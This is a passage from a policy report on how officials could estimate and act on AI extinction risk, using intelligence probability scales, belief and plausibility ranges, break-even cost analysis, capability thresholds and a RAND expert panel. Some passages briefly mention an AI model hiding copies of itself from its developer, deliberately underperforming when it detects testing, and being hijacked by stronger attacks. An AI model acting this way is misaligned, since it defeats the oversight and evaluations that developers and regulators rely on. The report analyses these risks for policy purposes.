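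| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 1%, which is low enough for forecasting most coups and missile tests. But it has no phrase for the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of AI extinction by 2100, or for a chance of one in a billion. The AI researchers' median of 5% falls on the line between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely". A reader who sees "almost no chance" will probably relax, even if the analysts mean 3%. An agency that wanted to use the scale for extinction would have to add lower bands, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

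Analysts also rate their confidence, meaning how far they trust the basis for a judgment. Confidence depends on the reasoning, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analysts understand the topic. An analyst could have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a little-known general has an even chance of seizing power. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts express their uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

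The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. A judgment on loss of control would therefore need at least two sentences. Here is how one might read, with an invented likelihood:

> People are very unlikely to permanently lose control of an advanced AI system before the end of 2036. We have low confidence in this judgment because it relies on expert opinion and on laboratory tests of current models. Evidence that a model hid copies of itself from its developer for several weeks would raise our estimate.

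If an agency published this, it would count as an official estimate, with an event, a date and a method. Congress would learn from it that the agency put the chance at 5% to 20%. Even 5% is more than the highest odds NASA gave for asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth, though "very unlikely" sounds reassuring. The estimate's last sentence is included because the directive asks analysts to name developments that would change their judgment. The format doesn't show how much "low confidence" should widen the range, so a reader can't tell whether the analysts would also find 1% or 40% reasonable.

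RAND's 2024 assessment called the likelihood of an AI takeover over a century "unknowable", and some analysts would refuse to grade it for that reason. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the CIA's website, describes a similar problem from the Cold War. Analysts had to judge whether an attack was coming, which was "literally unknowable" if the Soviets had not yet decided. The essay argues that they still had a duty to decide how likely it was and to convey exactly that. ODNI likewise tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". But the Cold War analysts could study how Soviet leaders had behaved before, and no comparable history exists for a superintelligent machine.

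A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security website, complains that the scale is "restrictive and cumbersome" and that analysts rarely consult it. The contributor remembers debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer only needed to know that it was likely. The complaint is fair when an analyst is answering a quick phone call, but a report on human extinction takes months, which leaves enough time to consult the scale.

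The directive binds only the intelligence agencies. CAISI and FEMA could borrow the scale, and so could the White House's AI task force.

### A die with three hidden sides

Each phrase on the scale still stands for a probability. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a probability alone is the wrong tool when people know so little. He uses a six-sided die to explain why in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026).

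Someone has seen only three sides of the die, one with a star and two blank, so between one and four of its six sides have a star. Based on this evidence, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. Assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give 1/3, but nothing about the die supports that assumption.

A range like this is sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose it costs $1 to roll the die and a star pays $10. The bet is worth taking if the chance of a star is above 1/10, and it is at least 1/6. If a star pays only $1.20, the bet isn't worth taking, because the chance would have to be above 5/6, which is impossible. If a star pays $3, the chance would have to be above 1/3, which it may or may not be. The person then has to look at another side of the die or choose how cautious to be.

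For AI, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to one: how certain an expert is that a catastrophe will happen, how certain the expert is that it won't, and how much the expert doesn't know. For the die, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Plausibility is one minus the certainty that the event won't happen. To get a single probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which gives 1/3 for the die.

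Two experts who both say 25% can therefore mean different things. One may be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. The other may have almost no evidence either way, and assign 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.3% to no catastrophe and 99.6% to ignorance. The first considers catastrophe fairly implausible, while the second can rule out almost nothing. An official might prepare for a known danger in the first case and pay for research in the second.

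Two groups can also disagree about the probability of catastrophe while having the same evidence for it. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, skeptics who put the probability at 0.1% and worried people who put it at 25%, and shows that both could have the same evidence for catastrophe (0.05%). The skeptics would have strong evidence against it (49.95%), and the worried group almost none (0.15%). An agency that wanted to resolve the disagreement would then have to examine the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, so this is only a possibility.

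Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, that it won't. A congressional committee could ask for all three at its next hearing.

Combining the answers is harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on what the analyst does when the experts contradict each other. The analyst can discard the contradiction and scale up what is left (Dempster's rule) or count the contradiction as ignorance (Yager's rule).

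| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The experts are certain it won't happen | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The experts are certain it won't happen | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The combined Belief in the first row is higher than either expert's, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. Both rules assume that the experts are independent. AI researchers mostly read the same papers, so an agency that used either rule could count the same evidence twice. Lohn offers another method for experts who aren't independent, which works more like an average.

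Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that experts would still be putting numbers on something they can't know. Belief and Plausibility are limits on the probability in the die example, but they may not be when experts contradict each other. Plausibility also rises with ignorance, so a threat that nobody had studied would score 100%. Lohn expects "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" for AI, which may lead to more aggressive policy. But a high Plausibility is a better argument for investigating a danger than for spending heavily to prevent it.

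### What the budget office asks of a costly rule

A federal agency that wants to make AI companies test their models has to justify the cost to the Office of Management and Budget. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an official guide for agencies, says they must submit a formal analysis of any rule they expect to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to materially harm an industry, jobs, public health or the like. Under the office's instructions, Circular A-4, agencies must explain why the rule is necessary, compare it with alternatives, and estimate the costs and benefits of each.

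The office revised the circular in November 2023. The January 2025 executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* told the office's director to revoke that revision and reinstate the September 2003 version, which is now the current one. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one, so an AI safety rule could pass the cost test and still be held up by this requirement.

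The choice of version affects the value placed on preventing dangers that are decades away, because the circular sets the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. The 2023 version used 2%, while the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. A benefit of $1 billion in 30 years is worth about $550 million today at 2%, but about $130 million at 7%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has already told its staff to use a rate that follows the 2003 text.

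The 2003 circular asks agencies for a formal numerical analysis of uncertainty for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more. Nobody can do this convincingly for AI extinction, but the circular also allows break-even analysis when an agency can't estimate a benefit. The agency works out how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then considers whether the rule could plausibly achieve that. Homeland Security has used this method for security rules because nobody knows how many terrorist attacks a checkpoint prevents.

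### What $1 billion a year would have to achieve

A break-even analysis of extinction needs a value for a life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives one in a table that the department updates as prices and incomes rise. The current value is $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $13.7 million for 2024.

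The $14.2 million figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Suppose an AI testing law costs $1 billion a year. Extinction would kill about 340 million Americans, a loss of about $4.8 quadrillion if each life is valued at $14.2 million. Dividing the cost by the loss shows that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of extinction by about 2 in 10 million. The 2024 value gives almost the same answer.

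The calculation includes only Americans, because the circular tells agencies to focus on people in the United States. Including all eight billion people at the same value would lower the answer to about 1 in 100 million.

The next table shows how much of the risk the law would have to remove if that risk were constant over the next 75 years.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Chance per year | Share of the risk the law must remove |
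|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 1,500 | 0.03% |
| 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | About 1 in 750,000 | 16% |
| One in a million | About 1 in 75 million | More than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.38% differ by a factor of thirteen, but both should support a law that removes 1% of it. Someone who puts it at one in a million should oppose any law that costs this much and has no other benefits. An agency could therefore decide without settling the disagreement between AI specialists and superforecasters. It would only need to ask whether the risk by 2100 is above or below about 1 in 65,000, the point at which even a law that removed all of the risk would only just repay its cost.

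### Objections to the sum

The department's value of a life comes from small risks to individuals and is meant for small trades like this law, which costs each American about $3 a year and reduces each person's own chance of dying by 2 in 10 million. One objection is that it is wrong to use this value for the death of everyone. Nobody could pay the $4.8 quadrillion, which is roughly 150 times what the United States produces in a year, but the analysis doesn't require anyone to. The objection is stronger in another respect, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from being born, and the department's value doesn't include that. People who care about future generations will therefore think the calculation understates the benefit.

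The law might also have no effect, or it might increase the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of reducing the yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 2% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by driving development to a country with weaker safeguards. On average it reduces the risk by 8 in 10 million, and it passes the break-even test. If the chance of raising the risk is 9%, the average reduction is only 1 in 10 million, and the law fails the test. At 11% the law does more harm than good, however little it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI are likely to increase the risk, and nobody who agrees with them will be persuaded by a break-even figure. The method works only when people are fairly confident whether a measure will raise or lower the risk.

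The most serious objection is that tiny probabilities can justify almost anything. A lobbyist could say that a $1 billion subsidy for a favored laboratory reduces the chance of extinction by 2 in 10 million, and nobody could prove otherwise. For better-understood hazards, the method sometimes shows that a project isn't worth its cost. RAND's 2024 assessment estimated that a three-kilometer asteroid strikes about once in 10 million years. Even if the strike killed every American, a perfect defense that cost $1 billion a year would be worth only half its price. An agency can reject that project because astronomers can supply the strike rate, whereas for AI the people who want the money can choose the probability themselves.

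An agency can rely less on a disputed probability of extinction by counting a law's ordinary benefits first. At $14.2 million a life, a $1 billion law also covers its cost if each year it prevents about 70 deaths from smaller accidents and attacks, or one cyberattack that would have cost $1 billion. Auditors could look for evidence of such benefits within a few years. If these benefits cover the law's cost, any reduction in the chance of extinction is an additional benefit. If they don't, officials should at least have to explain how the law would prevent extinction and compare it with other uses of the money. A law that cost $100 billion a year would need a much better explanation, because it would have to remove about 40% of the risk to cover its cost, even if the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate was right.

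### Acting on what a model can do

A capability threshold is a rule that requires a response once a model can do a specific dangerous task. Officials choose the task, design a test for it, set the passing score, and decide in advance what must happen when a model passes. They don't have to estimate how likely anyone is to misuse the model.

Suppose officials worry that an AI model could help people make biological weapons. They recruit students with no virology training and ask them to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure similar to one used to make such weapons. Half the students use the model and half use only a search engine, which is available anyway, so the test measures what the model adds. If the students with the model succeed at least twice as often as the others, the developer must block questions about such weapons and protect the model from theft before releasing it.

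Anthropic followed a rule of this type when it tightened its safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its new model was dangerous. This version of the rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe, so doubt leads to more caution. A rule that requires safeguards only after proof of danger gives developers less reason to look for that proof.

Biden's order used computing power as the trigger. A federal body could use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what to do about them. CAISI already runs suitable tests, but the government hasn't disclosed what it would do after an alarming result. If no response is set in advance, officials can receive the results without having to act on them.

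A threshold can justify a safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it guards against, but it can't show whether an expensive one is worth the money, because that depends on how often people would misuse the model. Officials also roughly judge the likelihood of an attack when they set the threshold, even if they never write that judgment down. If they thought attacks were almost impossible, they wouldn't require anything when the students' success rate doubled.

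Thresholds also depend on good tests. A stronger attack can raise a score sharply, as it did in the hijacking tests on Anthropic's agent, so a model that seems well below a threshold may already be past it. Officials can allow for this by setting the trigger lower than the level they fear. That leads to more false alarms, which may be acceptable if the response is another month of testing but probably not if it is a permanent ban. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Finally, a list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody thought of.

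### What 24 experts made of the options

Officials would also need to know which measures are likely to work. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 American experts in AI technology and policy considered this question. In three rounds of a Delphi process in January and February 2025, they assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might motivate developers to lower the chance of a catastrophe.

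The experts weren't optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end they were more doubtful about feasibility than at the start. They found rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years.

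Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do better to focus on measures that don't need the federal government. They suggest organized programs for disclosing flaws, and "safe harbors" that legally protect researchers who might otherwise be sued for probing a company's model.

The result gives limited support to voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord. The experts judged whether measures were feasible as well as desirable, so a low rating for mandatory audits doesn't necessarily mean audits wouldn't reduce the risk. Some may have thought audits would help but Congress would never require them. The experts also answered in the weeks around Trump's revocation of Biden's order, when federal rules must have looked especially unlikely, and the politics have changed a lot since. The panel had only 24 members, and a different group might have ranked the options differently.

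The experts could compare measures without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the best measure is worth its cost. To find out, an agency could ask a similar panel whether each measure would meet the break-even figure, which is a reduction in the yearly chance of extinction of at least 2 in 10 million for every $1 billion spent. The experts would only have to answer yes or no, though they might still disagree.
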